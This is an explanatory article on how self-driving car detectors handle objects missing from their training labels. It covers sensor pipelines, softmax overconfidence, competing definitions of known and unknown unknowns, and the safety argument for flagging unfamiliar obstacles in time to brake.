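# Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and why self-driving vehicles must recognise unfamiliar objects

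## How a driving system learns a fixed list of objects

Before a self-driving car can brake for a deer, its software has to find the animal in the sensor data. The object detector is the program that does this. It marks where things are and gives each one a name from a list that developers fix before training. If the list holds only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, the detector has no correct name for a deer. Researchers in open-world machine learning study how to make such a system mark the deer as unfamiliar and later add it to the list.

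### From sensor to brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules, each of which works on the output of the one before. The chain starts with sensors, and Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, combines three main types. Cameras record colour and fine detail, such as the state of a traffic light. Lidar sends out laser beams and builds a three-dimensional "point cloud" from the reflections. Radar uses reflected radio waves to measure distance and speed, even in rain or snow. Waymo (2024) announced that its current sensor set has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with a range of up to 500 metres. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras. Sensors do not classify objects, so they can detect a deer even if deer are not on the system's list.

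The perception module names objects. Its detector gives each object it finds a box, a class such as "car", and a score between 0 and 1. A tracker then links the boxes from one moment to the next to work out each object's path and speed. The prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The forecast depends on the class, because a car usually follows its lane and a pedestrian may turn round. The planning module chooses a path and speed for the vehicle, and the control module turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking. An early mistake affects the later modules. For example, the prediction module cannot forecast the path of an object that the perception module left out.

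Some current systems combine these modules. In 2024 Tesla replaced its chain with a single neural network that runs from camera input to the controls, a design that engineers call end-to-end. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that many systems described this way still have internal structure, and that developers train the parts together towards the final driving behaviour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design, in which one network fuses the sensor data and outputs objects, another predicts behaviour and proposes paths, and a separate layer checks the proposed path. Waymo also uses a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, to interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that such models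 are too slow for real-time control, so quick reactions still depend on the faster perception network.

A fully end-to-end network may have no list of objects that an engineer could read, but it may still be unsafe around deer. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that a network trained to imitate human drivers can struggle with situations that are rare or absent in its training data. This kind of failure is at least easy to see and count in a detector.

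### How a detector learns from labelled boxes

To train the system, people first draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images and name each object. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) labels each object with five values: its class, the two coordinates of the box's centre, and the box's width and height.

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, works in two stages. The first proposes regions of the image that might hold an object of any class. The second classifies each region and adjusts its edges. During training, an algorithm compares these outputs with human labels and changes the network's internal values in small steps to reduce the mismatch.

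Developers usually measure how well a proposed region fits a labelled box by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33. Developers set a threshold, often 0.5, above which a region counts as a match and takes the class of the labelled box.

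Regions that match no labelled box become training examples for one extra class, "background". *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a classifier with N + 1 outputs, one for each of the N known classes and one for background, whose probabilities add up to 1. The extra class helps because most regions of a street image hold only asphalt, wall or sky. Early detectors without it had to label every region as some object, which produced many false detections.

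The matching rule, however, uses only the boxes people drew. Suppose a deer stands at the edge of a training image and nobody labelled it. A region that fits the deer perfectly has an IoU of zero with every labelled box, so the training procedure treats it as background. Joseph and colleagues stress that the detector is therefore trained to dismiss the deer, rather than merely failing to learn about it. Such a deer is a known unknown, whereas an animal whose class never appeared in the training images is an unknown unknown.

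The history of one public dataset suggests how an animal can come to be missing from the list. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) released 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, with three-dimensional boxes for 23 classes. The labels include animals and debris, according to the survey *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2019). But the dataset's standard detection task covers only 10 of the 23 classes, as *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes. *SalienDet* (2023), a paper on detecting unknown objects, uses images from the same project and drops the animal class on the grounds that it has very few examples and is "rarely encountered in driving conditions".

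This is statistically reasonable, since a network learns little from a handful of examples, but the number of examples depends on where the cars drive. The nuScenes cars drove in Boston and Singapore, and a road through a forest would have given a different count.

### The conditions a system is built for

Developers also decide where and when a system may drive. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, calls this the operational design domain and defines it as the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, including limits of geography, weather, time of day and type of road. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the term in almost the same words.

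A draft United Nations regulation requires manufacturers to describe the domain in writing, covering geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

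A vehicle's operating domain can contain objects that are not on its detector's list. If a company includes rural roads in the domain, the vehicle may encounter deer whether or not the labels include them. A narrow domain helps because it contains fewer kinds of object, but even a fenced base has the occasional stray dog or fallen load.

### Why a confident score does not mean a familiar object

It would be convenient if the detector's score dropped whenever something unfamiliar came along. Often it does not, and the reason lies in the arithmetic of the last step. For each region the network first computes a raw score for every class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into values that add up to 1. For the class "car" it works like this:

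p(car) = e^z(car) / (e^z(car) + e^z(pedestrian) + e^z(cyclist))

Here z is the raw score and e is about 2.718. The raw scores below for a real car and a deer are invented, and they leave out the background class for now.

| | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores for a real car | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Raw scores for a deer | 3 | −4 | −5 |
| Softmax output, the same for both | 99.88% | 0.09% | 0.03% |

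Every raw score for the deer is 5 lower than the matching score for the car. This divides the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number, e^5 or about 148, which cancels out. Softmax therefore depends only on the differences between scores. The deer gave much weaker evidence of being a car, but its "car" score is still higher than its "pedestrian" score by the same margin as before, so the output is again 99.9% "car". The percentage measures how far the score for "car" exceeds the scores for the other names on the list.

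Trained networks behave this way too. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares two images, one of a kind the network was trained on and one from an unrelated collection of house-number photographs. The softmax score was 1.0 for the first and 0.99 for the second. But the raw scores differed in overall level, and the paper's alternative, the energy score, uses this difference.

*The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) makes the related criticism that softmax scores are not calibrated probabilities. If they were, about 90 of every 100 detections scored at 0.9 would be correct. Calibration is useful, but it would not by itself solve the problem of the deer, because engineers normally calibrate on images of the known classes, which do not include deer.

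Replacing softmax does not solve the problem. Some detectors, such as RetinaNet, score each class separately, so the scores need not add up to 1. The standard function for this turns a raw score of 8 into 99.97% and a raw score of 3 into 95.3%. The overall level of the raw scores now affects the confidence, but the detector still labels the deer a car with 95% confidence. Dhamija and colleagues warn that these detectors, too, will often confidently assign an unknown object to a known class.

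### Two ways to get a deer wrong

A closed-set detector can output only a known class or "background", so it can fail on a new object either by giving it the wrong class or by missing it.

A detector may give an unfamiliar object the wrong name. Dhamija and colleagues tested detectors trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection that includes cows and horses but no elephants. One of them, Faster R-CNN, labelled an elephant "cow" with a score of 0.96. On the road, this kind of error still puts a box in the right place, and the car may well brake for it. The greater problem is predicting how the object will move, because the prediction module will forecast the motion of a car for a deer labelled "car".

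The other failure is to treat the object as background. If the deer's scores in the table included a background score of 6, softmax would give background 95% and "car" only 5%. Most systems would not report a detection at 5%, so the planner would receive no box. It would then treat that stretch of road as empty unless some other check, perhaps on the raw lidar points, detected the obstacle. This seems to me the worse of the two failures for a car at speed.

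Ordinary tests hardly measure how often a detector misses unfamiliar objects. As Dhamija and colleagues describe them, these tests count a false negative when the detector misses an object of a known class, and a false positive when it gives a known class name to something else. If a detector that was never trained on deer misses one, neither count changes. Even their own open-set test only requires a detector to reject unknown objects, which is reasonable for software that sorts photographs, but a car needs to detect that something is there.

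### Open-set and open-world recognition

Sünderhauf and colleagues rank the learning abilities of a robot's vision system from 0 to 5. Closed-set detectors, which in 2018 included the best available, are at level 0, and systems that reliably identify unknown objects are at level 2. Researchers call that ability open-set recognition, meaning that the system names objects from its known classes and rejects the rest. Driving requires the stricter standard that Joseph and colleagues set for detectors, which must find the unfamiliar object and label it "unknown".

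Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, give the problem a geometric form. Think of each image as a point in a space where similar images lie close together, and draw a ball of fixed radius around every training example. Whatever lies outside all the balls is open space. For a class such as "car", with a recognition function f that is positive where the system accepts the class, the open space risk is

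R = (integral of f over open space) / (integral of f over the whole space considered)

This is roughly the share of the "car" territory that lies far from any car the system was trained on, and the deer falls in that share. Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold can make the risk as low as one likes, provided the score falls steadily with distance from the known examples. Softmax scores do not reliably fall this way, so a simple cut-off at, say, 90% accepts the deer as a car. Even when the guarantee holds, a threshold strict enough to remove all the risk may also reject most new cars.

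Open-world recognition adds learning to rejection. Bendale and Boult describe a cycle:

1. Reject: the system labels the deer "unknown" and stores the image.
2. Label: people go through the stored images and name the new classes they find worth adding.
3. Learn: the system adds "deer" to its known classes without retraining from scratch.
4. Repeat: the longer list goes into use, until a moose turns up.

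They would like every step automated, but assume human labelling in their own work. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adds a step before human labelling, in which software groups the stored unknowns into likely classes. It also uses a deer as its example. When the detector's confidence falls below a threshold, an alarm makes the car slow down or stop, and the learning happens later. One known hazard of this learning is catastrophic forgetting, where a network that learns to recognise deer gets worse at recognising pedestrians.

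The system has to reject an object as unfamiliar in time for the vehicle to brake. Collecting images, labelling them and testing an updated detector happen after the drive, so they don't help the vehicle respond to the first deer it meets.

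## Sorting unknown objects into unlabelled and never seen

Known unknowns are now usually defined as objects that appear in the training data without labels, and unknown unknowns as objects absent from it. The terms have changed meaning since they entered the field, and some authors still use older senses, so two papers that report results on "unknown unknowns" may cover different kinds of objects.

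Suppose a company trains a detector on street images in which people have drawn boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. None of the cars has snow on it. Many of the images include dogs, but nobody labelled them, and no image includes an electric scooter or a kangaroo. A vehicle using the detector then encounters a car under thick snow, a dog, an electric scooter lying in the lane, and a kangaroo. Which category each one belongs to depends on whose definitions the company uses.

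### Known unknowns as labelled negatives

The vocabulary comes from image classification, in which a program gives one label to a whole picture. Later authors trace it to *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014), a paper on recognising many classes with incomplete knowledge of the world. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, restate the three groups:

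- Known classes have labelled positive examples in the training set.
- Known unknown classes have labelled negative examples, which need not form meaningful categories.
- Unknown unknown classes do not appear in training.

A labelled negative is an example marked as belonging to none of the known classes. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) illustrates this with handwriting. The digits 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 are the known classes, the letters Z, I, J, Q and U are labelled negatives, and the remaining digits are unknown unknowns. During training, a program can learn from the letters that some marks are not among its known digits, but the remaining digits, such as 7, appear only in the test.

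Negative training examples help most with objects that resemble them. *LORD* (2023), which keeps the older vocabulary, describes such objects as easier to identify, while an unknown unknown can lie anywhere in the space of image features. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) found that most methods did well on the negative classes used in training and poorly on classes absent from training. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2020) explains that adding more negatives cannot solve this problem, because developers can collect counterexamples only of things they have thought of.

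The snow-covered car belongs to a known class, and the scooter and the kangaroo are unknown unknowns. The dog is harder to classify. It appeared in training without a box, and the training procedure treats every unboxed region as background. Miller and colleagues count a detector's "background" class among the known unknowns, so the dog could be one too, although nobody deliberately marked it as a negative.

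### Rumsfeld and the fourth group

Geng and colleagues expanded the three groups to four, citing Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary who spoke in 2002 of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Rumsfeld did not mention "unknown knowns", so researchers have had to define the fourth combination themselves. Geng and colleagues define it as a class with no training images but with "side-information", such as a description of its attributes. An unknown unknown has neither training images nor side-information.

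If the company had told its software that an electric scooter is a narrow board on two small wheels with an upright handle, the scooter would be an unknown known and the kangaroo would remain an unknown unknown. Recognising objects from such descriptions alone is called zero-shot learning. Newer "open-vocabulary" systems take the descriptions from a model trained on language and images. In *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge*, Gasperini, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues object that this only shifts the problem to another model, which has gaps of its own. Their example is a piece of broken car on the road after a crash, which would be hard to describe in words.

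Geng and colleagues also give a formula for how open a recognition problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (training classes + test classes))

The result is 0 when the test contains only the training classes, and it rises towards 1 as new classes are added. A test of the company's detector on its three known classes plus dogs, scooters and kangaroos has six classes, so the openness is 1 − √(6/9), or 0.18. If dogs count as a training class because they were in the training images, it is 1 − √(8/10), or 0.11. The formula comes from classification and includes no rule for choosing between these two values.

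### Why object detection needed another group

An image in a classification dataset has one label, for its main subject. A street scene contains dozens of objects, and the people who label it draw boxes only around the classes on their list. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) explains that one image can contain both known and unknown objects, so unknown objects enter the training set without labels. For example, images that a company collected to train a detector on cars may also contain unlabelled dogs.

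Dhamija and colleagues were the first to define the detection problem formally, using sets:

- Y is the infinite set of all objects that anyone could label.
- K contains the objects of the known classes. It consists of KK, the "known knowns" that resemble the training data, and KU, the "unknown knowns", which are unfamiliar views of known objects.
- U = Y \ K contains everything else (the sign \ means "without").
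- UK is the part of U that the detector should learn to ignore during training, such as grass, trees and sky.
- UU = U \ UK is the rest of U, which the detector meets only after training.

The snow-covered car is a known unknown (KU). Bad weather alone can cause an error. In one of the paper's examples, snow or rain led a detector to misclassify a known object as a bottle, with a score of 0.95.

The last line of the list puts every unknown object in either UK or UU, but the dog again fits neither well. The developers never chose to ignore dogs, as they would for UK, and dogs were already in the training images, unlike objects in UU. Dhamija and colleagues therefore added a group for such objects, the "mixed unknowns" or UM.

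Even their best-known example is hard to sort. The detector that labelled an elephant "cow" also labelled an elephant "horse", with a score of 0.93. Its training set, PASCAL VOC, has no label for elephants. COCO, a larger image collection, has 60 further classes, including elephants, and Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-set object detection* that many VOC images contain unlabelled objects from these classes. Elephants are therefore mixed unknowns if one appears in the background of any VOC photograph, and unknown unknowns if none does.

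In *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) held back some classes and removed every training image that contained one of them. Their detector had therefore never seen a sheep, yet it reported sheep as cows and horses with confidences of 98%, 93% and 90%. So the high scores do not depend on unlabelled examples in the training set.

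### Known unknowns as unlabelled objects

The 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues also redefines the terms. Known unknown classes appear in the training images but are unlabelled or labelled "background", so the detector learns to ignore them. Unknown unknown classes are absent from the images, so the detector has not learned to ignore them. Under these definitions, the dog is clearly a known unknown. In 2017, Miller had used that term for labelled negatives.

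Miller and colleagues wanted the change because the two groups lead to different errors. A detector that reports the dog as a pedestrian has failed to ignore dogs as it was trained to, which they call a closed-set error. If it reports the kangaroo as a pedestrian, they call that an open-set error. Earlier tests, including their own, could not distinguish these errors because neither group had labels. The distinction helps find the cause of a mistake, but ignoring the dog still counts as correct. That is acceptable for a robot that has to find cups on a table, whereas a vehicle that ignores the dog may run it over.

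Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *OW-Rep*, make the same distinction but expect the detector to find both kinds of object. Their known unknowns are unknown objects present in the training data, and their unknown unknowns are objects that the detector never observed in training. They note that the usual test for open-world detectors lets unknown classes appear unlabelled in the training images, and they built another test that removes all such images.

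Ammar and colleagues use plainer words for the same division, "unlabeled" and "unseen", and give an electric scooter as an example of an object absent from a self-driving car's training data. They call the unseen case the more realistic one. That may undervalue the unlabelled case, since street images are full of things that nobody has labelled, and a vehicle will meet those far more often than an unseen object such as a kangaroo.

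A similar division exists in segmentation, where the software assigns every pixel to a class instead of drawing boxes. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has 19 standard classes, and the pixels that fit none of them form a "void" area. According to Gasperini and colleagues, void includes the backs of traffic signs and street lights. Some methods learn void as an extra class, on the assumption that unknown objects will resemble it. Gasperini and colleagues argue that such a method cannot identify a sheep on the road unless its training images include a vast number of sheep.

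They call the sheep an "unseen unknown", which they define as any object outside the known classes learned in training. Taken literally, this definition also covers a dog hidden in the void pixels, so it is broader than the one in *OW-Rep*. In one experiment, though, they applied the stricter definition by choosing 16 COCO classes, including bears and fire hydrants, and removing every training image that contained any of the 16.

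### What counts as an object

All these definitions assume that people agree on what an object is. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) argue in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* that this assumption fails for detectors. A classifier only has to decide whether the subject of a picture is on its list of known classes, so "unknown" can mean anything else. A detector must first decide which parts of a scene to draw boxes around, and it is unclear whether a car's tyres, mirrors and headlights count as objects. Ammar and colleagues raise the same question about trees, buildings and a pedestrian's clothes. Without an answer, nobody can count how many unknown objects a detector missed.

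Hosoya and colleagues propose counting objects as unknown only if they belong to a known "super-class", a broader category that contains the known classes. For example, an app that recognises some animal species should flag other animals as unknown and ignore everything else. Ammar and colleagues extend this to several super-classes in one dataset of road images, and count any detection outside them as false.

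This makes testing possible, but it has an odd effect on the company's detector, whose known classes are vehicles and people. The electric scooter is a vehicle, so the detector should flag it. The dog and the kangaroo are animals, and no known class is an animal, so a detector that flagged them would score lower. Labelling a single animal class, perhaps cats, would make both dogs and kangaroos proper targets. Crash debris would still belong to no super-class unless someone created one for it. The rule is reasonable for comparing research methods, but it should not determine which objects a vehicle must detect, because that would then depend on which labels the developers happened to start with.

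### Definitions that depend on the detector's answer

Other researchers sort unknowns by how the model responds to them. For Mundt and colleagues, a known unknown is an unfamiliar input that the model cannot classify confidently, and an unknown unknown is one for which it usually gives a confident wrong answer. If the detector labels the kangaroo "pedestrian" with a score of 0.95, the kangaroo is an unknown unknown. If a retrained version gives it a score of 0.40, it becomes a known unknown, although the training images still contain no kangaroos.

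*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses "unknown unknown" more broadly, for any wrong label that a model gives with high confidence, whether or not the class is new. It attributes these errors to mismatches between the training data and real cases. The snow-covered car could therefore be an unknown unknown if the detector reported it as a pedestrian with a score of 0.9. Because the model's confidence doesn't reveal these errors, the method relies on an "oracle", usually a person, to supply the true label. It first groups the data by similarity and by the model's confidence, then asks the oracle about examples from different groups, concentrating on the groups where errors keep turning up.

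This sense focuses on dangerous mistakes, and a safety engineer might well prefer it for reviewing a finished system. It is less useful for planning one, because objects change category when the company retrains the detector or moves the confidence threshold, and nobody can sort an object before the detector has seen it. Dividing objects by training data is more stable and also shows what material the developers have. The company's images already include dogs that someone could find and label, but they include no kangaroos.

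"Unknown known" has an even less settled meaning. Geng and colleagues use it for classes with only a description, and Dhamija and colleagues use it for unfamiliar views. Two of at least three other uses appear in later papers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) applies it to any example of a known class that arrives after training, so every ordinary car on the road is one. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) uses it for a model's abilities that its designers have not noticed. An example would be the company's network learning to separate dogs from other background without anyone intending it.

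Mundt and colleagues mention the term but set it aside. They say it describes either a concept that people know and choose to treat as unknown, or one that the model cannot represent. The company's dog fits the first description, since the people who drew the boxes presumably knew what a dog was. Because the term has five meanings, it is of little use without a definition.

The table sorts the four objects under the main definitions.

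| | Snow-covered car | Dog | Electric scooter | Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, 2017 | Known | Unclear, perhaps known unknown | Unknown unknown | Unknown unknown |
| Geng and colleagues | Known known | Unclear, perhaps known unknown | Unknown known if the software has a description | Unknown unknown |
| Dhamija and colleagues | Unknown known | Mixed unknown | Unknown unknown | Unknown unknown |
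| Miller and colleagues, 2021, and Lee and colleagues | Known | Known unknown | Unknown unknown | Unknown unknown |
| Ammar and colleagues, by training data | Known | Unlabelled | Unseen | Unseen |
| Ammar and colleagues, by super-class | Known | Not a target | Unknown | Not a target |
| Gasperini and colleagues | Known | Unknown in a void area | Unseen unknown | Unseen unknown |
| Mundt and colleagues | Known if the answer is confident and right | Depends on the score | Depends on the score | Depends on the score |
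| Lakkaraju and colleagues | Unknown unknown if confidently wrong | Same | Same | Same |

### Questions that sort any object

With the definitions that Lee and colleagues use, a developer can place an object by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first answer that settles it:

1. Is it a separate object that the vehicle should notice? If it is only a part of something else, such as a tyre on a car, or ordinary scenery, it needs no group.
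2. Did people label examples of its class by name for training? If so, it belongs to a known class, even under snow.
3. Did people mark examples of it as none of the known classes? If so, it is a labelled negative.
4. Does its class appear anywhere in the training images without a label? If so, it is a known unknown. If not, it is an unknown unknown.

It is hard to tell whether an unknown object appeared unlabelled in the training images or never appeared at all. A company with millions of street images has no list of what is in their backgrounds, and making one would mean labelling everything. Researchers avoid the problem by taking a dataset that already has many labels and hiding some of them from the detector. Many detectors also start from a network already trained on other images, so an object missing from the street images, such as a kangaroo, may still have appeared in the earlier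 training.

Even a full inventory would not settle every case. Suppose all the dogs in the training images are terriers and labradors, and the vehicle encounters a Great Dane. Under Question 4, it is a known unknown, because its class is "dog" and the training images included dogs. But Valdenegro-Toro counts missing breeds as outside the training distribution and describes such gaps as holes in the training set. He also warns that unfamiliar examples close to the training data are the hardest to recognise as unfamiliar, because a model easily confuses them with what it has already learned.

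Whether an object counts as unknown depends on how finely people divide their classes. In one experiment, Hosoya and colleagues trained detectors on 150 species of bird and treated 50 other species as unknown classes, although a person would call all of them birds. A Great Dane is closer in height to a small deer than to a terrier, and for a vehicle, an animal's size and how it moves probably matter more than its breed or species.

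Strictly, one unlabelled kangaroo in a million training images makes all kangaroos known unknowns. In practice it changes almost nothing, because a single example has little influence on a large network and gives developers almost no material to work with. Gasperini and colleagues' remark about needing a vast number of sheep suggests that presence in the training set is a matter of degree. It would make sense to treat a class that appears only a handful of times as an unknown unknown and to record the number of appearances, but I know of no agreed threshold.

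Distance causes a similar difficulty. The training images may contain hundreds of unlabelled dogs, all about 100 metres away. A dog at 5 metres appears 20 times as tall in the image and covers about 400 times as many pixels, so it shows legs, fur and a face where the training images showed a smudge. Dhamija and colleagues put unfamiliar views of known classes, such as the snow-covered car, in a separate group. None of the schemes in the table has a matching group for unlabelled classes, so the nearby dog counts as a known unknown, like the distant ones. To predict how the detector will respond to the nearby dog, a developer needs to know how many of the dogs in the training images were close to the camera.

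## The safety argument for flagging unfamiliar objects

Whether an unfamiliar object appeared unlabelled in the training images or never appeared at all, the vehicle has to respond to it. Researchers who want driving systems to flag such objects reason roughly as follows:

1. Roads contain objects whose classes are missing from any training list.
2. A closed-set detector gives such an object a wrong name or treats it as background.
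3. Either error can cause a collision.
4. Nobody can complete the list in advance.
5. The system therefore needs an output that means "something is here that I cannot name".

The argument's last step does not quite follow from the first four premises. They show that a fixed list of names is not enough, but flagging unfamiliar objects is only one possible remedy. Developers could also collect more data, for example, or design vehicles to avoid obstacles without classifying them.

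### Support from three fields

Machine learning researchers usually base the argument on the variety of things on the road. Vieira, Félix and Macedo (2021), in *Open-World Active Learning with Stacking Ensemble for Self-Driving Cars*, argue that however much training data developers gather, they can always miss an object, such as a loose tyre or a box. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a mirror ball away from a dance floor. Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *AD4AD*, call the range of possible road hazards "virtually unbounded". They favour methods that learn what a normal road looks like and flag any departure from it, so developers need not predict what form a hazard will take.

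Singh, Rai and colleagues provide direct evidence for the second premise in *ORDER*. They trained Faster R-CNN on five classes, including people, bicycles and trucks, from a collection of Indian street scenes with 15 classes. The test images also contained about 96,000 objects from the other ten classes, such as cars, autorickshaws and animals. The detector labelled 21,539 of these objects, or 22%, as members of a known class. In a similar test on American street scenes with four known classes, it mislabelled 12,628 of more than 135,000 unknown objects, or 9%.

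These counts include only objects that the detector mislabelled. The detector had no "unknown" label, so it presumably treated most of the remaining objects as background or scored them too low to report. The percentages may not apply to rare objects, because many of the unknown objects were cars, which probably also appeared unlabelled in the training images.

On the third premise, Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (*UNCOVER*, 2024) consider a missed object more serious than a misnamed one, because the planner may still respond sensibly to an object with the wrong name. Sünderhauf and colleagues are more concerned about misnamed objects, and warn that a robot's actions can be catastrophic if it relies on a confident false detection. For a car, the danger of each error depends on where the object is and how it moves.

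Safety engineers contribute most to the fourth premise. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that surprises on the road may follow a "heavy tail" distribution, in which a great many kinds of event are each very unlikely but together pose too large a risk to ignore. If so, developers who drive until something fails, fix it and drive on might never reach acceptable safety. Koopman concluded that vehicles also need to detect when they encounter a surprise.

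His later essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares the problem to a lottery. Records of a million Powerball tickets would probably not include a jackpot, the result that matters most, because the odds are about 1 in 292 million. Severe crashes are also rare per mile and can easily be missing from training data.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, add that industry safety standards focus on hazards that engineers have identified, and assume that a person supervises the vehicle. In an ordinary car, the driver can notice a strange object that no engineer thought to list. A driverless car needs another way to notice such objects.

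*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, makes the argument without relying on a list of classes. It considers a model trained on one distribution of data and used on another. The paper requires that the model often perform well on the new distribution and detect when it is performing badly, ideally so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. One example is a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap. It also warns that a safety check such as "does my visual system believe this route is clear?" can fail silently if the check itself depends on a trained model.

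In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to roads, where even a stop sign can be tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer, and some of these signs do not mean "stop". They recommend research on anomaly detectors that warn people of potential hazards while raising few false alarms. They use "unknown unknown" for any hazard that nobody has identified, a broader category than object classes missing from the training images.

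### What labelling can cure

The argument applies differently to the unlabelled dog and the kangaroo, because the fourth premise fails for dogs. Once someone decides that dogs matter, people can draw boxes around the dogs in the company's images and engineers can retrain the detector. Until then, a flag is still useful because the company may not know which omissions are dangerous.

The company has no kangaroo pictures to label. It could buy some, but only if somebody thought of kangaroos first, and the same is true of mirror balls and every other missing class. The case for a flag is strongest for unknown unknowns, because the car first encounters them before the detector has had any labelled examples to learn from. The flag also helps with later encounters, because it marks the image for people to label. If the detector treats the kangaroo as background, the company may never learn that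 its car passed one.

The second premise is easier to establish for the dog, because the detector has learned to ignore dogs, whereas its response to a kangaroo depends on what the kangaroo resembles. Schmarje and colleagues point out that open-world methods often learn from unlabelled objects in the training images, but a real unknown object may be completely novel. Success with dogs is therefore weak evidence that a method will find kangaroos.

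### Why a fleet shares its blind spots

Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but vehicles with the same software tend to make the same ones. Suppose 1% of human drivers would fail to notice a mattress on the road in time. If 500 drivers came across one, about five would hit it, and the number would rarely exceed ten. Suppose instead that 500 driverless cars with the same detector came across one, and that there is a 1% chance that this detector cannot recognise a mattress as an object. The expected number of collisions is still five, but the actual number would be close to either zero or 500.

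This example is deliberately extreme. Light, distance and viewing angle vary, so cars running identical software would not fail every time, and a company would presumably stop its cars after the first few collisions. But this kind of risk can go unnoticed in a fleet with a good average safety record until its cars meet the object.

Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* reports that hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled and blocked traffic across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. The cause was an unfamiliar situation rather than an unfamiliar object, but the incident shows how a weakness that would hardly matter in a few dozen cars can disrupt a city when hundreds share it.

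Shared software also has an advantage, since a successful correction can reach every car. However, Hawkins (2026) notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that a software fix has not always resolved the problem. A flag would help most before any correction exists, provided the flagging method does not miss the same objects as the detector.

### The cost of a late flag

The system also has to raise the flag early enough. A car's stopping distance is

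d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the rate at which it slows. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 12.5 metres before braking and 44.6 metres while braking, or about 57 metres in all.

Each further second of delay before braking adds 25 metres to the stopping distance. The delay might come from a detector that keeps changing the object's label, or from a planner that waits for a clearer view. The table shows what happens if a deer is 57 metres ahead when the car first has enough sensor data to detect it.

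| Delay before braking | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the deer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 57 m | 0 |
| 1.0 s | 70 m | 48 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 82 m | 67 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 95 m | 82 km/h |

Braking one second later turns a stop just short of the deer into a collision at 67 km/h. The delay matters this much because the car spends that second at full speed, using up distance when braking would help most. On a wet road, where the tyres grip less, the car would need to start braking even earlier.

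The calculation also shows that a mild response is useful. If an uncertain flag makes the car slow from 25 to 20 metres per second before it identifies the object, the distance it then needs to stop falls from 57 to 39 metres. Slowing early can therefore make the car a good deal safer before the planner has determined whether a full stop is necessary.

### Can a car avoid objects without recognising them?

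A fallen tree blocks a car however the car's software classifies it. One could therefore argue that a car only needs to measure which parts of the road are free. If its lidar detects an object a metre high in the lane, the car can stop without identifying it.

This is a good objection to any claim that a car must classify everything. But it supports the need for a flag, because marking a space as occupied by something outside the known classes is a way of flagging it. The software must also keep that information, because the planner can't use laser points that were discarded for matching no known class.

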